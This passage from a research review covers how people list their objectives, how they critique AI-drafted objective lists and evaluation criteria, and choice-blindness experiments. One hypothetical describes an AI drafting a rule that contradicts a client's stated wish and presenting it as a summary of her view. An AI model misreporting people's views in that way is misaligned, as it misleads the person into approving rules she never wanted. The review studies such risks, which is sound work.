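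Study 3 included a better check. About five days after the matching, students rated each objective they had ticked from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important). The researchers added two entries. One, "allows me to mentor other employees", had not appeared on the master list or in anyone's own list, and averaged 2.9. The other, improving one's communication skills, averaged 4.7. It had been on the master list, but only five students had ticked it.

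Objectives that students had thought of themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised averaged 6.8. The difference is small but statistically reliable, so the forgotten objectives did matter slightly less. They still scored about two points more than an objective that most students had passed over, which would be surprising if students had ticked entries just for show.

Importance ratings can't rule out the possibility that the list persuaded people. If preferences often form in response to a question, as Slovic argues, a student may start to value alumni support when she reads about it and then sincerely rate it 7. People will even defend choices they never made, an effect called choice blindness. Evidence about objectives that people add without seeing any list would help.

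Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked 20 doctoral students to list their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. The students then got a second page with room to add more and five headings, such as "personal objectives while a student" and "professional objectives after graduating", none of which named a particular objective. They listed an average of 7.25 objectives at first and added 4.5 on the second page. A week later, the 16 students who had added any rated their additions 7.3 on average and their original objectives 7.7, a difference that was not significant. These students evidently had objectives that mattered to them but had not come to mind at first.

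In a larger experiment by the same researchers, 295 MBA students gave almost identical ratings to their first and later entries (7.28 and 7.23). This result deserves less weight than it seems to, because most of the students had read, before adding entries, that the objectives people forget are "just as important" as the ones they list. Some may have rated their later entries highly because they believed this.

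So the master-list figure of about half probably includes both values that people forgot and values that the list suggested to them. The dissertation study shows that people do forget values, but its sample of 16 students is too small to estimate how much of the half is due to forgetting.

### Getting people to remember more

Bond and colleagues asked 94 students to list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them 36 possible objectives and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough, and about 49% said they had thought about too few aspects of the decision.

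The earlier studies seemed to support the second explanation. When the researchers sorted the business-school objectives from 2008 into four categories, students had produced 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.6 in their worst. If they had remembered all four categories equally well, those figures would have been 1.8 and 1.4. Some of this difference would arise by chance, however, because the researchers picked out each student's best and worst categories after seeing the results, and even random forgetting leaves everyone with a best and a worst.

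The experiment with 295 students tested ways of making people think harder. The students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship, and then each received one of six requests to add more.

| Request | Objectives added, on average | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning that people usually miss half; add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
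| Same warning; add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Same warning; add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Same warning; add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Same warning; add any more, under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

When asked whether they had missed anything, four in five people added nothing. A few sentences warning how much people usually forget made additions about five times as common. Asking for more entries produced more, but students asked for nine averaged about five. Category headings made no reliable difference among people who had read the warning.

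A tool that shows a draft and asks "Is anything missing?" is making nearly the weakest request in the experiment. The students were reviewing their own lists, however, and people may be readier to find gaps in a list written by someone else. A critic told to find nine omissions may also invent some, which the table doesn't show. The importance ratings give no sign of this, but most of them came from students who had read the message about forgotten objectives being just as important.

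In another experiment, 158 new MBA students had one attempt to list their objectives for choosing a business school. Those who wrote under headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs" listed an average of 12.7 objectives, against 9.2 for those who worked on a blank page. Yet when they read the master list, students in both groups found an average of 7.9 relevant objectives they had missed. The headings led students to write more specific entries without covering more of what mattered to them. This suggests that the doctoral students benefited at least partly from having a second try, not just from the headings.

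### Why readers miss what a list lacks

A third group in that experiment started with four sample objectives: school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing course. This condition is the closest in these studies to giving people a draft and asking what it lacks. After adjusting for the four free entries, the group's lists were not reliably longer than those written on a blank page. On the master list, its members then recognised on average 10.8 objectives they had missed, about three more than either of the other groups.

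Showing people some items from a set can make the rest harder to recall, an effect memory researchers call part-list cueing. Three of the four samples concerned reputation, and a student who starts from those may keep thinking about prestige and never consider the cost of living or time with her family.

An older experiment found that people also fail to notice when something is missing from a list. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to organise the ways a system can fail. Their full tree sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven main branches: a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other people did the same with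 a tree that had three of the branches removed.

Leaving ignition faults off the diagram doesn't make them less common, so those cases should move to "all other problems". Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who see the full tree assign 40 cases to the three branches missing from the shorter tree and 5 to "all other problems". People who see the shorter tree should then assign about 45 cases to "all other problems". If they assign 15, they have wrongly spread the other 30 over the causes still shown.

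Fischhoff and colleagues found that car mechanics, like college students, were insensitive to what a fault tree left out. The mechanics knew that ignition systems fail, but they didn't use that knowledge when the diagram omitted ignition problems. Expert reviewers of an AI draft may also overlook what it leaves out.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, likewise say that people move too little of the missing branches' probability to the "all other" branch. They tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people don't think of causes that are no longer on the page. The second is ambiguity, meaning that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to and might, for example, put an ignition fault under the battery. The third is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They varied how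 credible the cover story was and separately measured which causes people could think of.

Each of these would need a different remedy in an AI draft. Prompts and new cases might bring missing values to mind, and clearer definitions would stop readers from assuming that "safety" already covers independence. Misplaced trust calls for a plain statement that the draft is incomplete, similar to the warning about people's own lists in the internship experiment.

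The fault-tree task differs from critique, however, because people were estimating how often things happen and weren't asked to name missing branches. They might have noticed more of them if asked directly.

Distinguishing recognition from recall reconciles the master-list studies with the fault-tree experiments. A reader can recognise any value on the list, including many she would have forgotten, but she has to recall missing values from memory, and reading the list may make them harder to recall.

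An invented example shows what this means for the order of the steps. Suppose 20 things matter to a client of the home-care agency. Unaided, she can recall 45% of them, or 9, and an AI draft contains 12. If she writes her own list before reading the draft, she should name about 45% of the 8 things the draft lacks, or 3.6, so the two lists together cover about 15.6 of the 20. If she reads the draft first and her recall of the things it lacks falls to 20%, she adds only 1.6, for a total of 13.6.

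Either way she ends up with many more values than the 9 she could list alone, so the draft is worth having. But if she sees it first, she finds two fewer of the values it omits, which are the ones the agency wanted her to find. The arithmetic also assumes that the values missing from the draft are as easy to recall as the others. If the AI tends to leave out whatever people forget, even a client who writes first will add little.

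### What an AI leaves out

In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert looked for omissions in AI-drafted lists of objectives. Their benchmarks were lists from six published studies in which decision analysts had worked out the objectives for an organisation or a public policy. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for objectives for the same six decisions. They used a one-sentence request and a longer prompt that explained what makes a good set of objectives for each decision, which produced 12 lists. They described each decision in their own words to make the model less likely to retrieve the published answer.

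They scored each list from 1 to 7 on nine properties. One was completeness, meaning that the list includes every consideration that might reasonably affect the choice. The median completeness score was 2.75.

| Decision | Completeness (short prompt / long prompt) | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuating large buildings | 1.5 / 1.5 | Risks to responders, effects on friends and relatives, property operations |
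| Assessing junior soldiers | 2.5 / 3.5 | Motivation, resilience, confidence, self-esteem and work ethic (short prompt) |
| Energy use in a defence department | 6 / 5.5 | Little |
| Cybersecurity planning | 1.5 / 3 | Actual effects of an attack, apart from one catch-all entry (short prompt) |
| Automated driving | 2 / 2 | Speed and comfort |
| Choosing early-stage drugs to develop | 5 / 5 | Economic cost to society |

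Most of these lists had 20 entries, including both lists for building evacuation. A manager who read 20 sensible objectives about getting people out safely could easily fail to notice that none concerned the firefighters going in. The fault-tree results give some reason to expect such oversights.

Much of the length came from what decision analysts call means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. For automated driving, the model proposed minimising response time. A fast response matters because it prevents crashes, so anyone who weights safety and response time separately counts part of safety twice. Simon and Siebert also warn about splitting bias, the tendency to give a value more total weight when a list divides it into several entries. A draft can therefore distort the balance between the values it includes, as well as omit others.

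The individual objectives were mostly good. The median score was 6.25 for being understandable, and 5 for whether the decision could affect each objective, whether anyone could measure it, and whether the necessary information was obtainable. The lists as a whole did badly, with median scores of 3 or less for being free of duplication, short, and limited to what matters.

The long prompt made little difference, although it explained all nine properties and included an instruction to leave out means objectives. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six. The prompt called for a complete list but didn't identify what was missing, and completeness scores rose for two decisions, fell for one and stayed the same for three.

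Simon and Siebert tried two further techniques on the cybersecurity and drug decisions. In one, they gave the model nine devices that analysts use to help people think of objectives, such as imagining an ideal option. In the other, they criticised the model's first list and asked for a revision. They could tell it that two objectives overlapped, for example, but not how to restate them. With both techniques together, the lists shrank to six entries each, and the scores for duplication and length improved a good deal. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity but fell from 5 to 4.5 for drugs. The critique did little to make the lists more complete, perhaps because the experts, unlike critics outside the exercise, were not allowed to name a missing objective outright.

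The scores are expert judgements. Simon and Siebert each rated all 12 lists, then discussed their ratings and made a few small changes. Their final ratings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.93). At least one author of each original study then reviewed the scores. One author thought the objectives missing from a list were relatively unimportant, so Simon and Siebert raised its completeness score. All the judges knew an AI had written the lists, and the reviewers were comparing them with their own published work, which could have made them harsh about anything that differed from it. Three more decisions from other journals gave similar results.

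Nobody asked ordinary people to write lists for the same six decisions, so the study can't show whether the AI leaves out more than they would. Keeney, who wrote the building-evacuation study, thought the AI's two lists for it were "better than most individuals could create", though not good enough for a serious analysis. His research with Bond and Carlson makes it plausible that the lists were better than most people's.

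The model's age limits how far the scores apply to current systems. The scored lists all came from GPT-4o mini, although INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 among the tools compared. Simon and Siebert report that their main findings held with other tools, but those tools are also well behind current ones.

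Newer models may well leave out less. Rerunning the same six decisions would not be a reliable test, because the benchmark lists are published and a newer model may have been trained on them. Training data may already have affected the result for defence energy, the one decision where the AI's lists were nearly complete. Simon and Siebert suggest that the model did well there because the analysts had taken their objectives from public documents, which were probably in its training data. If so, progress could be uneven. A better model might produce excellent objectives for a ministry that publishes its strategy and still miss objectives that the clients of one home-care agency have never written down.

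### Putting the two lists together

Simon and Siebert recommend a four-step procedure. People and the AI first draft separate lists of objectives, and people go before the AI so that its entries don't anchor them. Bond and colleagues give the same advice about master lists, and also suggest that people try to double their own list before looking at anyone else's. An analyst then merges the two lists and removes inessential or redundant entries. In the third step, the AI improves the wording of individual objectives, while people group similar ones and make sure each can be judged separately. Finally, people check the whole set against the decision it is for, and go back to an earlier step if something is wrong.

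They have not tested whether this procedure produces better lists than either side could alone, but they illustrate it with the defence-energy decision. They made up a human list of nine objectives, deliberately not a very good one, and the AI supplied 12. Six objectives appeared in both lists. The merged list kept these and three others. Reducing energy consumption came only from the human list, and protecting the supply from attack and reducing the logistical burden on operations came only from the AI's.

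The merger also removed two objectives that only the human list contained: creating domestic energy jobs and avoiding political friction. An analyst at a defence department may have good reasons to leave those out, but residents of a town that depends on a power plant might disagree. Whoever merges the lists decides which omissions count as mistakes, so it makes sense to show critics the rejected entries as well as the final list.

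The rewording step needs checking too. The analysts gave the AI the objective "Minimize energy consumption", and it returned "Minimize total energy use without reducing mission capability". The new version settles a trade-off that the analysts had left open, because it rules out any energy saving that reduces capability, yet it reads like a clearer statement of the same idea. Simon and Siebert advise rejecting changes that make the list worse, which requires comparing each new entry with the old one, including those that look like improvements in style.

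## User studies of people correcting a draft

Simon and Siebert's experts criticised an AI's lists on behalf of organisations. In other studies, participants use a system built to learn what they themselves want, and researchers record their objections. Some participants read and edit a specification, while others see only its results, such as a chatbot's replies.

Software learned from users' complaints about results before LLMs existed. In the 2000s, Pearl Pu, Paolo Viappiani and Boi Faltings developed recommender systems based on example critiquing. The user gives a few requirements, the system shows her some options, and she states a further preference when an option violates it. Someone looking for a flat might ask only for two rooms and a low rent, then mention her commute when she sees a cheap flat an hour from her office.

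Like the home-care agency's test cases, the options can reveal only the preferences they involve. A catalogue is limited to flats that are for rent, but an LLM can invent a case to test a particular point or ask the person directly.

### Questions and invented cases

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences. The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 either invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions about what they liked and why. A comparison group had the same five minutes to write a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles subject only, two more groups labelled existing news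 stories that the system picked either at random or for variety.

Everyone then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 predicted each person's answers from their interview, labels or paragraph. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. For example, if it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. Answers to an average question were about as divided as a 77–23 split, so a model that made the same predictions for everyone could not have done very well.

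Li and colleagues count 6 of 10 settings in which the interviews did better than the paragraphs, and 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, although the groups discussing bread were too small to rule out chance. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing paragraphs, and often less so.

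For email addresses, the paragraphs people wrote made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. The difference could be noise, but some people had written rules they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted "user@domain.edu".

Cases could also bring out reasons that people would probably leave out of a general statement. One participant approved of stealing bread for a starving child, but not when the thief could afford the bread and the shop was closed, because breaking in would damage the shop. Another accepted taking bread from a large company to feed a family, but not to get back at the company.

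The people who wrote paragraphs also rated how well they had covered their preferences, from 1 to 7, before and after seeing the test cases. The average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for stealing bread. Li and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how complete their own descriptions are, which fits with the MBA students recognising objectives they had forgotten to list. However, some of the fall may come from a change in the question, which was first about people's preferences and later about the issues raised by the test cases. Someone could describe her interests accurately and still have written nothing relevant to a particular article about yoga.

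No participant revised a paragraph after seeing the test cases, and none read a draft by GPT-4, because the interview transcript itself served as the specification. The study is evidence about how to get information from people before a draft exists, not about whether they can repair a draft once a test case exposes a gap.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the participants, to see whether simulated people could replace real ones. The methods that worked best on simulated people also tended to work best on real people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements about stealing bread. The moral personas were very simple, such as someone who subscribes to "a Kantian code of ethics", and newer models may play such roles better. Still, the substitution failed on moral judgement, where a developer would most need critics.

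### Turning reactions into principles

ConstitutionMaker, a tool by Petridis and colleagues, gives people a list of principles that is easier to check and correct than an interview transcript. The list grows as they praise, criticise or rewrite a chatbot's replies. The tool turns praise into a principle about what to keep doing, and criticism into one about what to change. When someone rewrites a reply, it infers a principle from the difference between the two versions. It also suggests possible reasons for praise or criticism, to help people who can't easily put their own into words. Each new principle is added to the chatbot's prompt and affects its later replies.

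Suppose a carer at the home-care agency sees the reply "Your father should eat more protein" and changes it to "Has he said why he isn't eating?" The tool might propose the principle "Ask a question before giving advice." That suits worried relatives, but it would be dangerous when a neighbour reports that a client has collapsed. The carer's edit is consistent with many principles, and she may not notice that the proposed one is too broad, though she can at least read it and narrow it.

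In a user study with 14 people, Petridis and colleagues compared the tool with a cut-down version in which people wrote the principles themselves. Participants felt that the full tool let them turn their feedback into principles more easily and with less mental effort, and they thought the resulting principles guided the chatbot better. These impressions come from the conversations in which people wrote the principles. Testing the principles on fresh conversations would be more demanding, because a principle that is too broad usually looks fine in the exchange that prompted it.

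### Standards that change during grading

EvalGen, a tool by Shankar and colleagues, has people criticise both the specification and the outputs. Nine practitioners who had built LLM software each tried it for up to 40 minutes. Their main task was to check GPT-3.5 Turbo's work on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to name up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies but not hashtags, and describe each in a sentence. GPT-4 proposed criteria for a good answer and participants edited them. Participants then graded answers as good or bad while GPT-4 turned each criterion into a short program or an instruction to an AI judge. The study had no comparison group.

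Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's criteria matched what they wanted. They usually deleted some and added one or two of their own. Two people chose to grade some answers before seeing any criteria, and both found this useful. Others wished they had done the same, including one who thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 answers first.

Criteria drift affected five of the nine participants, and it took two forms. People added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants wanted every entity to be a proper noun, so at first they failed any answer with an entity that wasn't. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

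Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault is how the loop should work, but a relaxed standard is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realised that their rule was stricter than the task needed, or they may have got used to a model that often broke it. The difference would matter to the home-care agency. A client who reads ten replies telling her to stay indoors might end up objecting only to the rudest, and the agency would record the drop in objections as an improvement.

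Grades can also mislead when people try to be consistent. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to match earlier grades. At the end, Shankar and colleagues asked everyone to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the finished checks agreed with their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. People gave low ratings mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria when they graded.

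Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift, because people were adapting their criteria to the behaviour of one model. They compare this to the way teachers often update a marking scheme after seeing their students' mistakes. On that view, a developer who switches to a new model may have to ask people to reconsider their criteria. The 40-minute sessions were too short to show whether standards would become stable.

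In a separate test without outside participants, two of EvalGen's designers graded 84 outputs from a medical task and 100 product descriptions. They chose EvalGen's criteria and gave it 16 of the grades for each task. They compared it with SPADE, which selects criteria automatically and was given all the grades. On product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks, while SPADE caught 49% with nine. On the medical task, both tools caught only 33%, EvalGen with three checks and SPADE with five. Both also rejected 39% of the good product descriptions. Having the designers choose the criteria clearly helped on only one of the two tasks.

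### Finding a standard or fitting it to the examples

When people write new criteria after seeing outputs, they may have discovered something they care about or just described what was in front of them. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* by collecting criteria in two stages.

The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person read three requests to an AI in their field, such as one for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease. They spent about ten minutes on each request writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers to it and spent about 15 minutes adding or rewording criteria. Five LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic went through the same two stages. The data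 come from August 2024, so the models are old. In the second stage, people criticised the AI answers, but only to improve a specification they had written themselves.

The table gives the average number of nutrition criteria per person or model for some of the themes. The "after" figures count only criteria that they added or reworded after seeing the answers.

| Theme | Dietitians, before / after | Lay people, before / after | LLMs, before / after |
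|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 / 4.2 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 10.0 / 6.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Understandable answer | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |

The dietitians wrote fewer criteria about follow-up questions in the second stage, perhaps because their existing ones needed no changes, so a fall in the table doesn't necessarily mean that people had stopped caring about a topic.

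The dietitians wrote nothing about whether answers were understandable until they had read some, and then they wrote more about it than anyone else. They seem to have discovered a real criterion rather than reacted to quirks of the examples, because some of the lay people had raised the same concern before seeing any answers.

Other new criteria extended concerns that people already had. One dietitian already had a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which she considered harmful, she added a criterion ruling them out. The answer seems to have reminded her of more diets of a kind she already distrusted.

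Some criteria, though, closely followed the answers shown. After reading an answer that began by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that a good answer should say straight away whether a product is ideal. Across the study, people and LLMs started with different criteria and ended with more similar ones, which often described features of the answers they had just read. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

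Their design can't fully separate the two explanations, because all the participants in a field saw the same three answers. If half had seen different answers, criteria that both halves wrote would probably have been discoveries, and criteria that only one half wrote would be suspect. The study also had no group that took a second look without seeing any answers. Some of the new criteria might have appeared anyway, since Bond and colleagues' doctoral students listed several more objectives for their dissertations when they got just another page and some headings.

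In the second stage, people often wrote criteria about something the answers had got wrong or left out, while the LLMs mostly described what the answers contained. Sometimes their criteria conflicted. One LLM wrote that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wrote that it should not use the term "glycemic index". For a student stuck on an equation, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, but an LLM's criterion called for all the next steps. The LLMs had only brief instructions, and a better prompt might have produced better criteria. But if an AI drafts criteria after reading its own earlier answers, a mistake in those answers could easily end up in the specification.

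Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs, and that lay people contribute theirs while trying out the system. They also suggest having LLMs draft simple checks from the request alone. They have not tested this procedure, or whether the source of the criteria affects how reliable the scores are.

### Changing the text, the judge or the verdict

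When a critic disagrees with an AI judge, she can rewrite the criterion, use a different judge or change her own verdict. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) observed people doing all three. Their 15 participants were data scientists and engineers who wrote criteria in ordinary language, ran an AI judge on some outputs and compared its verdicts with their own. Each did six tasks, and together they ran 131 evaluations, or about one and a half per task. They had the judge score outputs one at a time in some evaluations and choose the better of two in others.

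People ran more evaluations when they scored outputs one at a time than when they compared pairs, and they found the judge's explanations more helpful. They preferred single scores when they wanted clarity and control, and pairwise comparison when the criterion was subtle or subjective. When they disagreed with the judge, they made criteria narrower or broader. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied tasks so that the wording doesn't become too specific to one task. Replacing the judge changes the verdicts even when the specification stays the same, so reproducing the results requires knowing which judge produced them.

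One case from the EvalGen study shows why wording matters even when people can grade as many outputs as they like. Two participants each had a rule against hashtags. One meant that if a tweet mentioned #Nike, the answer shouldn't list Nike at all. The other was happy to see Nike listed as long as the # symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. More grades would not have helped the first participant, because none of the available programs checked for what that person meant, but a sentence explaining the rule might have helped.

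Another EvalGen participant wanted to tolerate failures on some criteria but insist that an answer "must absolutely pass" others. The tool had a single limit on how many good answers the checks could wrongly reject, and such a limit treats a missing bullet point much like an invented fact.

Rubrics that add up points have a similar weakness. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, describe a tool that scores writing on each of several criteria and combines the results as

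Overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / L

where s is the level that the writing reaches on a criterion, w is the weight of that criterion, and L is the number of levels. The weights add up to 100. In one of their examples, the weights are 25, 20, 30 and 25, and the writing reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, for a score of 56. Now suppose the home-care agency used the same formula with four equally weighted criteria, one of them privacy. A reply that got the lowest level for privacy and the highest for everything else would score 80. If some breaches of privacy are unacceptable however good the rest of the reply is, the agency has to say so in a separate rule.

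In iRULER, the specification is a rubric written by a person. An LLM assesses it using a rubric for rubrics, which Bai and colleagues compiled from research on what makes rubrics work. The LLM explains its scores and suggests changes, and the person decides what to do about them. The person can then use the rubric to get feedback on a piece of writing. The tool explains why the writing got the level it did and why it didn't get a higher one, and proposes edits that would raise its level.

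Bai and colleagues ran one experiment in which 48 people revised a piece of writing and another in which 36 people created a rubric. Each person used either iRULER or a simpler system, such as a non-interactive rubric or ordinary written feedback from an LLM. People who used iRULER produced better writing and better rubrics. They also found it more helpful, easier to control and closer to their own judgement. Six other people used both parts of iRULER on writing of their own choice, moving back and forth between the text and the rubric.

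An LLM scored the results, and Bai and colleagues checked its scores against an existing set of expert ratings and the judgements of two experts. The scores support the claim that the rubrics were better made, but they are weaker evidence of whether the rubrics captured what their authors cared about. A scorer using a general standard for rubrics can identify two levels that mean the same thing or a criterion too vague to apply, but not a value that the author forgot.

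### An AI's account of someone's values

In all the studies described so far, people knew what the system was trying to learn. In a month-long study by Yun and colleagues, 20 people chatted with Day, a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to talk like a good friend. Its instructions contained nothing about values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over 3.3 hours. Then, in interviews lasting up to 90 minutes, they saw for the first time what an AI had concluded about them.

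The 20 participants began with a map of topics from their chats, sorted under headings such as work, people and culture, with evidence and reasoning behind each entry. Eighteen agreed that the map was accurate. Several said it showed connections they hadn't noticed, and some felt exposed.

Most of their objections were to parts of the map that rested on limited evidence. One participant said that if she kept telling Day about her job, it would know only about her job, which was a small part of her life. Another thought the map gave weight to something he had barely discussed. A third noticed that the AI ranked technology and maths above subjects he had never mentioned, as though not mentioning them meant he didn't care about them. People also complained that the AI missed cultural nuances and relied on stereotypes. They cared about degree too, since an answer could express the right opinion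 more strongly than they would.

Next, participants rated answers that an AI had written as if it were them. It answered two general questions, one about wealth and one about community and individual freedom, and three that the participant would ask to vet a potential friend. Each question had four unlabelled answers, one based on the participant's chats, one on their scores from a standard values questionnaire, one on the opposite of their values, and one on no information about them. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

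| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community and freedom | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Nothing about the person | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Answers written without any information about the person still got ratings near the middle of the scale, which makes a rating of 4.8 less impressive. What the AI had learned about the person accounts for about one point of that rating, and sometimes more. Answers based on a month of conversation were rated only slightly higher than answers based on 19 numbers from a questionnaire, and no higher on the question about wealth. Some participants, however, found the questionnaire-based answers unspecific, which suggests that the chats added personal detail more than they corrected the AI's idea of people's values.

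In the last stage, the AI filled in the same questionnaire on each person's behalf. The questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. The AI's answers agreed moderately with people's own, but it consistently overestimated how much they valued self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

The chats may have contained little evidence about tradition. Only 6% of the topics fell under culture, compared with 22% under lifestyle and 16% under work, and people may rarely explain to a chatbot why a family custom matters to them. The scoring could also link the two errors. Yun and colleagues subtract each person's average rating from each of her 19 value scores, so the results always add up to zero. If the AI's answers are adjusted the same way and it scores self-direction too high, some other values must come out too low.

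An agency that drafted rules from casual conversations could make the same kind of mistake. It might learn much about clients' wish to make their own decisions but little about the religious or family customs they expect carers to respect. Because the errors are mostly in the same direction, talking to more clients would not average them out. The agency would do better to ask about customs directly.

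By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but this general opinion doesn't show whether they found their own portraits accurate. With the labels hidden, only 5 of the 20 had picked the AI's portrait over their own questionnaire answers. So at least 8 of the 13 agreed that AI can understand values even though they thought their own answers described them better. Only 7 of the 20 agreed that AI systems can have values.

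Yun and colleagues warn that even inaccurate explanations may persuade people, and they present their results as evidence about perception. The participants examined a specification of their values in more detail than anyone else in these studies, since they could read the AI's reasoning for all 57 items. However, the AI did not revise its account in response to their comments, so the study does not show whether their objections would have led to a portrait they preferred to their own questionnaire answers.

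### How far small studies go

Studies of this size are good at finding what can go wrong. A problem that affects one user in five has about an 87% chance of appearing at least once among nine participants, compared with 37% for a problem that affects one user in 20.

These studies are much worse at measuring how often something happens. Criteria drift affected five of the nine people who used EvalGen. Even if they had been a random sample of practitioners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 81%. They had volunteered in response to a post about the difficulty of checking AI judges, so they may have thought harder about their criteria than most people would. Yun and colleagues recruited through personal and professional networks, and all their participants were in their twenties. A study of 85-year-olds who receive home care might find different omissions and privacy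 worries.

People criticised drafts or outputs for a few minutes or an hour, and no study measured how a corrected specification worked in daily use weeks later. More participants would not make up for this lack of follow-up. In a fair test, people would correct a draft, and some weeks later researchers would apply the original and corrected versions to new cases. The same people would then choose between the results without knowing which version had produced them. A second group would need to spend the same time on the draft without seeing any cases, to show how much seeing cases helped.

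## How a draft changes its critic

When people are asked to choose between an original draft and a corrected one, their preferences become the standard for judging the correction. That standard is less reliable if reading the draft has changed what they want. A client who would never have let carers tell her son about her falls might agree to this after reading a well-written rule allowing it. Her approval alone doesn't show whether she thought it over and changed her mind or went along with the first wording she saw.

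### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people would notice if a survey reversed their moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They recruited 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements on a clipboard from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues in Sweden, such as whether the government should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

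A lightly glued slip of paper on the first page hid reversed versions of some statements. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When they turned back to the page, their ratings were next to statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

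Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, mostly on the spot, saying for instance that they must have misread the question. But 69% missed at least one. Three raters, who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

The undetected reversals moved people's ratings by an average of 4.4 points, so indifference doesn't explain why people missed them. People noticed reversals more often when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of those at the ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

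An AI could accidentally do something similar by misreporting what a person told it. Suppose a client says that carers may not discuss her falls with her family, and the AI drafts a rule allowing it. If the AI presents the rule as a summary of her own view, she might approve it and even explain why she holds that view. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants had more reason to trust ratings they had marked themselves than she would have to trust an AI's summary.

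In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick with AI outputs. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected reply as the one they had selected. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, perhaps because they had no stake in the answers and could no longer see the two replies side by side. In some explanations, people praised features found only in the rejected reply, while other explanations still fitted the original choice. This is a problem for methods that draft principles from people's stated reasons, such as Bell and colleagues', because people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they didn't make.

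### A week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the effect lasts. People recruited at a Swedish university rated 12 political statements on a tablet. The software then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Everyone read the four answers aloud and could change them by pressing a button, and half also had to explain them. Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

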